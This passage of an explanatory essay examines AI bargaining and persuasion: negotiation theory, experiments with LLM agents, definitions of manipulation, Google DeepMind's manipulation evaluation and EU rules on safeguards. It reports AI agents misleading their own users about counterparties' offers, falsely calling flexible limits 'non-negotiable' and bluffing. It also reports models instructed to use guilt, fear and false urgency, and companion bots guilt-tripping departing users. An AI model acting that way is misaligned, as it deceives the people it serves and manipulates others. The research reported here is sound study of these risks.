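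It can also make rounds faster, but that helps less than one might expect. Suppose the two sides have discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9 for a day's delay, and they start exchanging offers every minute instead of every day. Both now lose far less by waiting a round, but the more patient side still gets about 91% of the surplus.

Delegation's effect on patience could matter more. People are impatient in negotiations partly because they dislike negotiating. If delegating removes that dislike and raises the owner's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.97, the owner's share against the same buyer rises from 53% to 79%. This would be a structural advantage of the kind that the stakes argument predicts. But it exists only against a buyer who still bargains in person. If the buyer also delegates and both discount factors are 0.97, the first mover gets only 51%.

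Rubinstein also studied a version in which each round costs a fixed sum, whatever the size of the deal, and the side with the lower cost takes everything if it makes the first offer. Suppose a round costs the buyer £2 in irritation and the owner a penny in computing, and the owner starts by offering the buyer none of the £1,000. If the buyer makes a counteroffer, the owner will refuse anything below £999.99, because the owner can get the full £1,000 a round later. The buyer would be spending £2 to gain a penny. The outcome is the same if the costs are £2 and £1.99, which seems unrealistic. But lower costs don't guarantee a win in the war of attrition, where neither side can propose a compromise.

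A principal can also instruct an agent to act more patiently than the principal is. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over supply contracts in 9,840 negotiations. In most of them, the instructions gave each agent both sides' discount factors, which are higher for more patient parties. Among the factors that the main experiment varied, these numbers accounted for 90% of the variation in how the agents split the gains. When leading models from different companies bargained, buyers got 81% of the gains if they had the higher discount factor (0.9 against 0.4) and 46% if they had the lower one. Theory predicts a much larger gap, of 91% against 13%.

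Liang and Xu then tested which discount factor a principal should write in the instructions. When a seller's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average if the instructions gave it as 0.9, so sellers can earn more by pretending to be patient. The results for buyers were less consistent, and five models did better when the true factor was 0.9 but the instructions gave a lower one.

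In these negotiations the other agent read the false number in its own instructions and had no reason to doubt it. A person buying a car from an AI agent would have only the agent's word that the owner was in no hurry. Like many car dealers, an AI can bluff about this without showing embarrassment.

### Commitment

Even an impatient bargainer can do well if it can't back down. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) argued that bargaining power often comes from giving up the freedom to concede. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. If the buyer simply refuses to go higher, the seller has little reason to believe it. But suppose the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than the house is worth, so a seller who knows about the bet can only take $16,000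 or lose the sale.

Stubbornness can help a negotiator. Schelling observed that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is obstinate. Most people don't like to seem unreasonable, so they justify their demands and offer to compromise. Someone who doesn't mind seeming unreasonable can keep repeating the same low offer. An AI agent could do this too, but it only helps if the other side believes that the agent won't change its offer.

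It is unclear whether people would believe an AI that refused to give way. Tomaino's participants thought that an AI would be hard to persuade, which should make its refusals credible. Schneier (2026), in *Human Trust of AI Agents*, quotes the abstract of an experiment that suggests otherwise. Participants played a guessing game for money, in which perfectly rational players would all choose zero. Participants chose lower numbers against language models than against people. Those who chose zero explained that they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate. A person who expects cooperation may treat an AI's refusal as an opening position. But this is weak evidence, because guessing numbers is very different from haggling.

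People who have seen chatbots give way under pressure have another reason to doubt a refusal. A firm can address this by enforcing its limits outside the model. Schelling noted that an agent gains bargaining power from instructions that are hard to change, provided the other side can see this. For example, a shop could use software that blocks vouchers above £30 and publish the limit, so that arguing with the chatbot for more would be pointless. But a human agent with the same limit would be equally committed, so the AI's indifference would give the shop no extra advantage.

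An AI agent that has no reputation also can't pledge one, although its principal can. Schelling described such a pledge as a powerful means of commitment, and sometimes the only one. A union leader who has convinced the members that they can get $2 an hour can't easily return with $1.60, and the employer knows it. Caring about face can also make threats credible. In Bert Brown's bargaining experiment, people retaliated at their own expense after an audience had mocked them.

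Commitment is risky for both sides. If the buyer has committed to paying no more than $16,000 and the seller to accepting no less than $19,000, the sale fails, even though both would have preferred any price in between to no sale. Two inflexible AI agents could fail in the same way.

### People offer an AI less

The players in Rubinstein's bargaining model care only about their own gains. Real people often care about fairness too, but they may care less about it when bargaining with a machine. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) tested this in March 2026 with 78 participants at the University of Osaka.

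Each participant played ten rounds. In every round, two players had up to three stages to divide 100 points. The first player made the offers in stages one and three, and the second player made the offer in stage two. If the last offer was rejected, both got nothing. Each stage of delay multiplied the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4. Roles changed at random between rounds, and participants received money for one randomly chosen round.

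There were three groups of 26 people:

- The first group bargained with one another.
- The second group bargained with GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, and knew that its points would not count towards anyone's payment.
- The third group bargained with the same model, but its points might go to a person. Each participant had a 50% chance of receiving what an AI in the same role had earned against somebody else.

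Working backwards gives the offer that purely selfish players would make:

1. In stage three, the second player gets nothing by refusing, so the first player can keep all 100 points.
2. In stage two, the first player can look forward to those 100 points, which are worth 60 after the delay. The second player therefore has to offer 60 and keeps 40.
3. In stage one, the second player can look forward to those 40 points, which are worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 after the delay. The first player offers 16 and keeps 84.

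The table shows what people did when they made or received the opening offer. Almost nobody offered 16. Fu and colleagues counted an offer as unfair if it gave the other player fewer than 50 points.

| Opponent | Average offer by people | Equal splits offered by people (out of 130) | Unfair offers accepted by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 27 | 85.3% |
| AI | 38.2 | 9 | 86.0% |
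| AI whose points might go to a person | 38.3 | 11 | 97.6% |

People offered the AI 3.5 points less than they offered one another, and proposed an equal split a third as often. The AI's lack of stakes therefore made people somewhat less generous to it.

It is less clear which missing stakes were responsible. An AI presumably doesn't mind a low offer, but in the second group nobody was going to get its points either. If offers were low because nobody would get the points, they should have risen in the third group, but they didn't rise significantly. However, the researchers had told the third group only that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings, so participants had to work out for themselves that their opponent's points might go to someone else. A survey afterwards found that most understood the payment rule, but many said it hadn't affected their decisions much.

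The rule seems to have affected how people responded to unfair offers. They rejected 18 of 129 from the AI in the second group, but only 3 of 126 in the third. Rejecting an unfair offer normally punishes the player who made it, but here it could also cost another participant money. The statistical test overstates how certain the difference is, because it treats these decisions as independent even though the 26 people in each group made several each. A regression that controlled for the offers and participants' personal characteristics gave the same result.

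Having no stakes may help an AI slightly when it makes the unfair offer itself. Over all ten rounds, people accepted such offers from the AI about as often as from one another, but in the last five rounds they were more willing to accept them from the AI. They also reported less anger and disappointment when bargaining with it. People may come to feel less insulted by a low offer when it comes from an AI.

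GPT-5.4 bargained like a player who cares about more than points. It opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 cases, which was more than people offered it on average. It also rejected 41 of the 226 unfair opening offers it received. In 40 of those cases, its own counteroffer would have left it with less than the offer it had rejected. On average, it proposed to keep about 41 points, worth roughly 17 after the delay. People reject unfair offers out of anger or self-respect even when doing so leaves them worse off, and the model may have learned this pattern from human writing.

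People who moved first earned an average of 56.3 points against the AI and 51.4 against another person. Part of the reason is that 8% of rounds between people ended without a deal, compared with 2% of rounds against the AI.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Fu and colleagues cite a study by Borthakur and colleagues in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from humans. They also describe an experiment by Chen and Huang in which human retailers negotiated with AI suppliers. Most results resembled those of negotiations between people, but the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could only exchange formal offers. Removing conversation helped the AI in that case, which is surprising if its advantage comes from what it can write without embarrassment.

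### Whose name is on the agent?

AI agents can also bargain with each other on people's behalf. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a week-long market for 69 of its employees. In December 2025, each employee told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents, each with $100 to spend, posted listings and haggled in the company's chat system, and no one could intervene. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the goods.

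Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, but only one counted. In two, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, and the median price in the market was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

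People didn't notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the set of deals that Haiku made. A principal who sees only the final price has little evidence that the other side is better at bargaining, which someone haggling in person might sense.

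The employees' instructions about style mattered less than the model. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. After accounting for asking prices, aggression had no significant effect on sale prices, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. With 69 people, a small effect would have been easy to miss. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's instructions to their agents did affect the results.

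One employee, whom Anthropic calls Mark, asked his agent to go easy because the other traders were his coworkers and he wanted them to think of him as "nice and not a haggler". The agent had no social standing of its own to lose, but it was bargaining in Mark's name, so his social stakes shaped its instructions. Such an agent may hold back much as a person would, as may a campaign chatbot that writes in a candidate's name, and this limits premise 1 of the stakes argument. A firm's chatbot has less reason to hold back with strangers.

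Delegation can also let people do things that would embarrass them in person. Another employee, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. It begged the whole market for a bicycle and wiped away an imaginary tear while haggling the price down from $75 to $65. Rowan was presumably joking, and everyone knew that an AI was doing the begging.

Project Deal had no market in which the employees haggled for themselves, so it can't show whether they would have got better or worse prices without their agents.

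### When the principal stays involved

The Claude agents in Project Deal worked alone, but many users will want to check on their agent and approve its deals. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested what difference this makes in 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model bargained only with a copy of itself. In some negotiations, both agents had only a written description of their user's preferences. In others, one agent could consult a user, played by another model.

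Agents earned 13.7% more on average when a user was present, and they made smaller concessions in six of the seven games. The gain came from what the user contributed, since it disappeared when the user only gave replies such as "I'll leave it to you". The gain was 7.0% when the user took part only in an opening conversation. Claude Sonnet 5, however, did not earn significantly more.

The agents also became more likely to claim commitments they didn't have. With a user present, they presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17% of negotiations, up from 3%. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". This is Schelling's tactic without a binding commitment behind it, so the other agent had little reason to give way. Use of the tactic was only weakly related to what the agents earned.

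In 13% of the negotiations with a user, the agent misled its own user by misreporting what the other side had offered or leaving out an important alternative. One agent urged its user to accept a price, claiming the seller wouldn't go lower, though the seller had never said so. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Misleading the user didn't increase earnings either. Someone who delegates to avoid a pushy salesperson could therefore end up being pressured by their own agent.

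The users in this study were models, so real people might affect agents differently. Pan and colleagues don't know why the agents changed their behaviour. Models could have learned to imitate human representatives, who may bargain differently when they have to answer to the people they represent.

### Do models hold out for a good price?

Having nothing to lose only benefits an agent if it uses that to hold out. Several studies found that models concede too readily. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately valued the colours differently, so trading could make everyone better off. They then ran the same games with groups of language models, mainly GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

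People proposed trades that looked fair, but the other players often rejected them. The language models made cautious offers that gave away more, and other models usually accepted them. In games with three colours, people achieved 59% of the possible gains and the best models 62%. A simple program with no language model, which calculated which trades the others would accept, did better than both. It achieved up to 80% by making selfish offers, even though many were rejected, and is a good example of a negotiator that feels no embarrassment.

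People and models never traded with each other in that study, so it doesn't show that people would have exploited the models. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people did exploit models, partly through persistence. An AI's unlimited stamina is little help in bargaining if the AI gives in to repeated requests.

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared people and models in a negotiation over a house. The seller would accept $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000, but neither knew the other's limit. People typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the two. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. The models playing the seller often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. Models also failed to adjust when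 the researchers gave one side more time or a better alternative, and some deals ended at the opposite extreme.

A year later, in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use what they know about the other side. Two larger models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, bargained over the price of a car and nine other terms, such as delivery time and warranty. Cosentino and colleagues told some agents which terms mattered most to their opponent. A good negotiator who learns that the buyer badly wants quick delivery will charge for it. But when only the seller had this information, the buyer did better and the seller did worse. The sellers' written reasoning showed that they understood the buyer's priorities, but they simply gave the buyer what it wanted.

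Telling the agents to plan what to ask for in return for each concession didn't make the final agreements more efficient. The agreed price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on what the two sides valued. This looks like another form of sycophancy.

Conceding too much is probably a weakness of particular models that developers can reduce. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, the middle group in 0.6%, and the strongest group, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in none. Opus also beat Haiku in Project Deal. Shah and colleagues had earlier concluded that bargaining doesn't improve with better models, but they tested only four small OpenAI models, each against itself.

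The models that Liang and Xu tested also bargained very differently. When a model bargained with itself, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Against its American rivals, the strongest Qwen model was the weakest seller, keeping only 27% of the gains. As with the accuracy of AI persuaders, having nothing to lose can't explain such large differences between models.

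### Does it pay to be nice?

An agent that doesn't care what others think could also be rude. In the largest test of this, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Some negotiations were over the price of a chair. Others were over rental agreements and job offers, where both sides could gain by trading one term for another.

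The researchers had another model score each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and concern for the other side. Warm agents reached deals more often, which earned them more points overall in the negotiations with several terms. In negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents got less and dominant ones got more.

In a hypothetical example, a blunt agent closes 60% of its negotiations and earns 10 points from each deal, while a warm one closes 80% and earns 8. The warm agent averages 6.4 points per negotiation and the blunt one 6.0, although the blunt agent would be ahead if both closed deals equally often. Avoiding rudeness can therefore make a negotiator more successful, which counts against premise 3 of the stakes argument.

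The evidence has some weaknesses. People who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways, and GPT-4o-mini is an old model that was mostly bargaining with copies of itself. When Liang and Xu limited their agents to numerical offers without messages, the strongest models split the gains much as before or, in Google's case, shifted them towards the seller. Warmth probably matters more in open-ended conversations, where a negotiation can fail for reasons other than price.

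Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, suggest a more promising way for an AI to benefit from having no social stakes. Negotiation textbooks advise people to be warm towards the other side and firm about their own interests, but people find this hard to keep up, especially when they are tired or someone is shouting at them. An AI agent could stay friendly to a hostile customer while refusing a refund, then treat the next customer as if nothing had happened. Vaccaro and Curhan propose experiments to test which mixture of warmth and dominance works best, but report no results. Staying both warm and firm would be hard for models that drift from their assigned character in long conversations or agree too readily.

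## Manipulation and the safeguards against it

A chatbot that stays friendly while a customer says no for an hour may be good at its job, or it may be manipulating the customer. The difference matters because most laws and company policies restrict manipulation but not persuasion. They allow much of what makes AI persuasive, such as its speed.

### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with coercion and rational persuasion, but they disagree about how to define it. The March 2026 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions into three groups.

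On one view, manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily notice. This definition covers misdirection and many framing tricks, but not nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Widening it to all influence that doesn't work through reasons would make it too broad, because it would then include dressing smartly for a job interview.

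Another view is that manipulation is trickery. The manipulator puts the target in a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, a fixation on something unimportant, or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. Iago does this to Othello by making him jealous without cause. But people also commonly call it manipulative when a teenager nags for a new phone, which involves no trickery.

Other philosophers focus on pressure, where the manipulator attaches a penalty to refusing, but one too mild to count as coercion. In an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King, a doctor makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms. This account covers nagging but not Iago's manipulation, which relies mostly on deceit.

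Counting influence as manipulative if it fits any of the three accounts covers the most cases, but leaves open what they have in common. It also raises the question of intent, since many people doubt that an AI has any. The philosopher Michael Klenk avoids this question by defining influence as manipulative when the influencer doesn't care whether the method shows people real reasons. His account can apply to a firm that tests a hundred replies to "goodbye" and keeps whichever holds users longest, even if nobody there planned a guilt trip.

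### When having nothing to lose makes conduct manipulative

Suppose a chatbot arguing for a car-free city centre makes 37 true claims in 15 minutes. The reader can see every claim and leave at any time, but can't check them all. None of the three accounts clearly applies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has made clear that they don't want them is being excessive but not manipulative.

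Flooding a reader with evidence can become manipulative when the evidence is selective. If the chatbot leaves out a study in which shops lost trade, the reader may form a false belief about the balance of evidence, which is a kind of trickery. It is also trickery if the chatbot's operator counts on readers to mistake a long list for a strong case. People can do all of this too, even when they have a reputation to lose, as a lawyer does who buries the other side in documents. Having nothing to lose makes it easier for a chatbot to flood a reader with evidence, and its speed makes it much easier, but neither makes the flood manipulative.

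Nagging is a clearer case of manipulation. Suppose a charity's bot asks someone for the twentieth time to give £10 a month. The request hides nothing and may contain no false statement, but each message irritates the person a little, and agreeing would end the irritation. This puts pressure on them to agree, although the pressure is slight if they can block the bot with one tap. The bot's lack of social stakes removes the embarrassment and discouragement that would usually have stopped a person sooner, but it isn't what makes nagging manipulative, since people with plenty at stake also nag.

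A neighbour's twentieth visit suggests that the cause matters to them, because they risk their standing with people by nagging. A bot has no such stakes, so its twentieth message isn't evidence of how much the cause matters. If the charity hopes that people will read the message as a sign of urgent need, the nagging is also trickery.

The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues studied are different. Suppose a user says goodnight and the chatbot replies that it will be lonely. A friend who says this may really be lonely, and it is reasonable to feel some guilt about leaving them. If the chatbot loses nothing when the conversation ends, the user has no reason to feel guilty. On the trickery account, the reply is then manipulative partly because the chatbot has nothing to lose, though the same words from a friend may not be.

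Knowing that the partner is an AI doesn't prevent this. The users in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment knew they were talking to an AI, and many were still polite to it. The verdict would change if an AI turned out to have feelings that a goodbye could hurt, or if the chatbot had a good reason to keep the user there, for example because the user had hinted at suicide.

### Google DeepMind's evaluation

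Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to measure manipulation directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They distinguish a model's propensity (how often it uses manipulative cues) from its efficacy (how far it changes people's beliefs and behaviour). They argue that propensity matters even when the attempts fail, because trying to manipulate people fails to respect their ability to decide for themselves.

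Nine studies included 10,101 people: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Each participant considered a public policy, divided an investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious. About a third of participants read cards that favoured one option. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues. In the other half, they instead told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

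Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted how many people became more convinced of a view the model shared, and how many who had disagreed crossed the midpoint to the model's side. The second count therefore included someone who moved from 49 to 51 but not someone who moved from 10 to 45. Participants could also act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus to try the supplement.

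Another model searched the policy conversations for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- disparaging other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Gemini used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. If cues had been equally likely in every reply and independent between replies, about 37% of five-reply conversations would have contained at least one even without those instructions (1 − 0.912⁵).

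More cues didn't reliably lead to more persuasion, however.

| Topic | Gemini compared with the cards | Effect of telling Gemini to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | more effective on three of four measures | no significant difference |
| Finance | more effective on three of four measures | more people became surer of their view; no difference in converts or money staked |
| Health | mixed | more people changed sides |

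In the health studies, Gemini without the manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at making people surer of their view. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training made it repetitive on health, and participants did rate it as more repetitive there. The health cards also included quotes attributed to ordinary people who had tried the supplement, which may have made the cards unusually convincing.

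Appeals to guilt and fear correlated with less persuasion, while disparaging others and making people doubt their surroundings correlated with more. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference. A model may appeal to fear because the person is already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is. Indian participants' results also differed from those of British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons.

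The evaluation provides less evidence about manipulation than its size suggests. The model hid its goal in both kinds of conversation, so there was no comparison with a model that was open about its goal. Comparing conversations to cards also mixes the effect of manipulation with the effect of being able to ask questions. The list of cues would catch the companion's guilt trip, but a flood of true claims or a polite twentieth request would score zero. AI does both of these more easily than people, so a developer that relied only on this list could miss them and conclude that a model doesn't manipulate.

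### What the rules cover

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 5(1)(a) applies only when all of these conditions hold:

1. Somebody sells, launches or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. Those techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or aim to, and lead to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
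4. The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's guidelines add that the technique must plausibly have caused the change in behaviour and the harm. Intent to manipulate is not required. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a system that presents arguments and appeals to emotion is engaging in lawful persuasion if it explains its objectives and how it works.

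A flood of true facts doesn't meet the second condition unless the facts are selected deceptively. A persistent bot or a clinging companion might meet it, but the harm condition is harder to satisfy. The Future of Privacy Forum says regulators should consider cumulative effects and how long they last, which could matter for a lonely user after months of guilt trips. But the effect on each individual still has to be significant, so a shop that manipulates thousands of customers out of £60 each may fall outside the ban.

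Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or social or economic situation, a list that doesn't include politeness. A 2026 amendment extended Article 5, but the new ban concerns sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL describes.

An older rule in EU consumer law deals with persistence more directly, banning traders from making persistent and unwanted sales approaches by phone, email or other remote media, except where national law allows such approaches to enforce a contract. The ban doesn't require proof of deception or harm. But it only protects consumers from traders, so it doesn't apply to a political campaign's bot.

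Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI. The amending law did not change that date. It gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

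Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice before the conversation that the user is dealing with an AI is usually enough. Riskier uses, such as AI companions, financial advice and complaints handling, are likely to need reminders, so the shop's chatbot might have to remind the customer with the kettle. Calling a chatbot an "assistant" isn't enough. An AI agent that deals with people must also disclose whom it is acting for. The Commission stresses that a use can comply with Article 50 and still be illegal under other rules.

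Article 50 does not limit how much an AI writes or how often it asks, and its basic notice does not disclose that a chatbot is trying to change people's minds.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. It lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the code, like Article 5, defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes.

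Leading developers treat persuasion differently in their safety frameworks. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, with a threshold for models that could cause severe harm at scale by substantially changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework that April, leaving it to be handled through rules on model behaviour and customer use, and through investigations of influence operations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for persuasion in 2025, though its usage policy prohibited influence operations. A threshold for severe harm can catch a model that might swing an election, but it won't stop one that gradually pressures customers into spending a few pounds at a time.

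### Matching safeguards to advantages

The AI's advantages have different causes, so a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

| Safeguard | What it offsets | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | people may not know that the speaker has nothing to lose | people learn to ignore notices |
| Limits on length and speed | AI makes claims faster than people can check them | less useful information, slower help |
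| Limits on repeated requests | AI doesn't get discouraged | fewer reminders that people want |
| Cooling-off period | people agree while tired or under pressure | delay for people who are sure |
| Claim checking | people can't tell which claims are false | computing time; loss of some true claims |
| Liability for the deployer | the AI has no reputation of its own | vaguer, more cautious answers |
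| Notice that the AI can be persuaded | people stop arguing because it seems pointless | longer disputes, and better terms for those who push |
| Literacy training | people don't know how AI learns to persuade | time, and some resistance to good advice |
| AI agent for the user | only one side has a tireless speaker | loss of privacy, and an edge for whoever has the better agent |

### Labels, notices and training

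In experiments, AI labels often made no difference to how easily people were persuaded. Sometimes they made people harder to persuade, as in Ballot and colleagues' conversations about COVID-19, and sometimes easier, as in Tomaino's work. A law requiring labels therefore can't be relied on to protect people from being persuaded.

AI labels are more useful against invented identities. The Reddit accounts that posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor could not have kept up the pretence if they had been labelled. Labelling protects people from a false impression of the speaker's stakes, even if it doesn't make them better at judging an argument.

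Disclosing the chatbot's purpose looks more promising. It roughly halved the chatbot's influence in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, though people may have reacted more to the instruction to conceal the goal than to the goal itself. In the debunking experiments by Costello and colleagues, the AI still weakened false beliefs when participants knew that it aimed to change their minds. Disclosure may therefore weaken persuaders with poor evidence more than those with strong evidence, though the experiments differed too much in topic and design to be sure. Such a difference would be useful, because a notice that halved every persuader's influence would also halve that of a chatbot giving sound advice about vaccines.

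Telling Tomaino's participants that an AI could change its mind made them argue more. This is easy to do, but the claim has to be true. If a shop's chatbot can't make exceptions, inviting customers to argue would only waste their time. If it can, the shop could state what the chatbot may offer, such as a voucher of up to £30. Polite customers would then know about the voucher, as stubborn ones do, but nearly everyone would ask for the full £30.

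Training might help people deal with more than one kind of persuader. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a tutorial called LLMimic, in which people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate example answers, and pick the better of two replies to earn a reward. They also see how models learn to use emotional appeals and personal details. A control group watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

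The analysis covered 274 American adults. After the tutorial or video, each interacted with an agent built on GPT-4o in one of three situations. The agent asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money for no particular cause, or helped them book a hotel while promoting certain options as "Featured". The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower in the group that had done the tutorial. If half of the control group had been persuaded, about 37% of the trained group would have been.

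The evidence is thin, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 4% to 65% lower odds. Fan and colleagues ran the persuasion tasks in the same session as the training, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts a month. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts after the tutorial and the video, which suggests that the tutorial did more than make people suspicious. But persuasion succeeded less often in all three situations, including the appeal for a real charity. Among those who paid, trained participants gave more to the charity than untrained ones ($71.81 against $62.45 on average) and less to the agent with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). That hints at better judgement, although dividing 274 people by situation, training and whether they paid leaves very small groups.

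### Limits on volume and persistence

Limits on length and speed have the clearest evidence of reducing an AI's advantage. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, these limits removed the AI's lead over coached debaters, but they also cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. If four in five claims are accurate, the reader loses about 20 accurate claims to avoid five inaccurate ones. Someone who wants to understand a tax rule would be worse off with these limits, especially if they had to wait 90 seconds for each reply.

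Such limits make more sense when a firm or campaign has told the AI to persuade. Regulators would have to see the AI's instructions to know this, and ordinary users can't see them. A milder design would give the three most important reasons first and more on request. Readers could still get the information but would have time to check some of it. The AI would choose the three reasons, though, so this wouldn't solve the problem of selection.

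A limit on repeated requests stops an AI from asking again where discouragement would stop a person. If every request has an independent 5% chance of success, allowing three requests instead of 20 cuts the chance of eventual success from 64% to 14%. But if people's answers never change, the limit doesn't reduce an honest sender's success, and people who would keep refusing receive 17 fewer messages. The limit reduces success mainly when repetition wears people down or when their circumstances change between requests.

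The limit has to apply to the firm, because a limit on each account is easy to evade. The Chinese lender in the debt-collection study switched callers and phone numbers, and software can do that at almost no cost. People should also be able to opt out of the limit, since many want a second reminder about a medical appointment.

Companion apps need a different rule, one that requires the chatbot to end the conversation when the user says goodbye. This is feasible, since Flourish already avoids putting emotional pressure on users who are leaving. The rule would need an exception for users who seem to be in danger, and a firm could misuse that exception to keep other users talking. Regulators could check for this by comparing how often the chatbot cites danger as a reason to keep talking with how often users have mentioned any danger.

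Cooling-off periods protect people after the conversation is over. EU law already gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, though voters can't withdraw their votes. The right to withdraw helps someone who agreed to a purchase at one in the morning because they were tired, but it may not help much against good arguments. The effect on opinions that Hackenburg and colleagues measured took months to fade. At a steady rate of decline, nearly nine-tenths of it would remain after two weeks, though people probably forget more quickly at first. Someone who still believes a false claim about a kettle on day 14 has no reason to return it.

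How well a cooling-off period protects customers also depends on whether they have to cancel the purchase or confirm it. Under the usual rule, the purchase stands unless the customer cancels, so people who forget are stuck with it. Asking customers to confirm a day later would protect them better, but some would lose purchases they wanted. Confirmation could make sense for a large loan or a monthly donation, where a day's delay does little harm.

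### Checking claims and making firms pay

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used software to check claims on a large scale in 2025. A developer could run a similar check before each reply and remove claims that fail.

Checking each claim for accuracy would make AI persuaders more honest and probably only slightly less persuasive, since false claims contributed little to persuasion in that study. It would not stop them from misleading readers with a selection of true claims. It can still prevent harm, because a reader who is persuaded almost as much, but by accurate information, is better off.

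The checker will also make mistakes. If it wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, a conversation with 30 true claims would lose one or two of them. That matters little unless the checker tends to reject one side's claims. If it does so on contested political questions, whoever sets its standard could influence far more readers than any single persuader could.

Holding the deployer liable, as courts in Canada and Germany have done, works best against false statements that cost people money and that they can later discover were false. It does nothing to stop an AI from persuading people with large numbers of true claims, and does little about persistence unless the law bans that separately.

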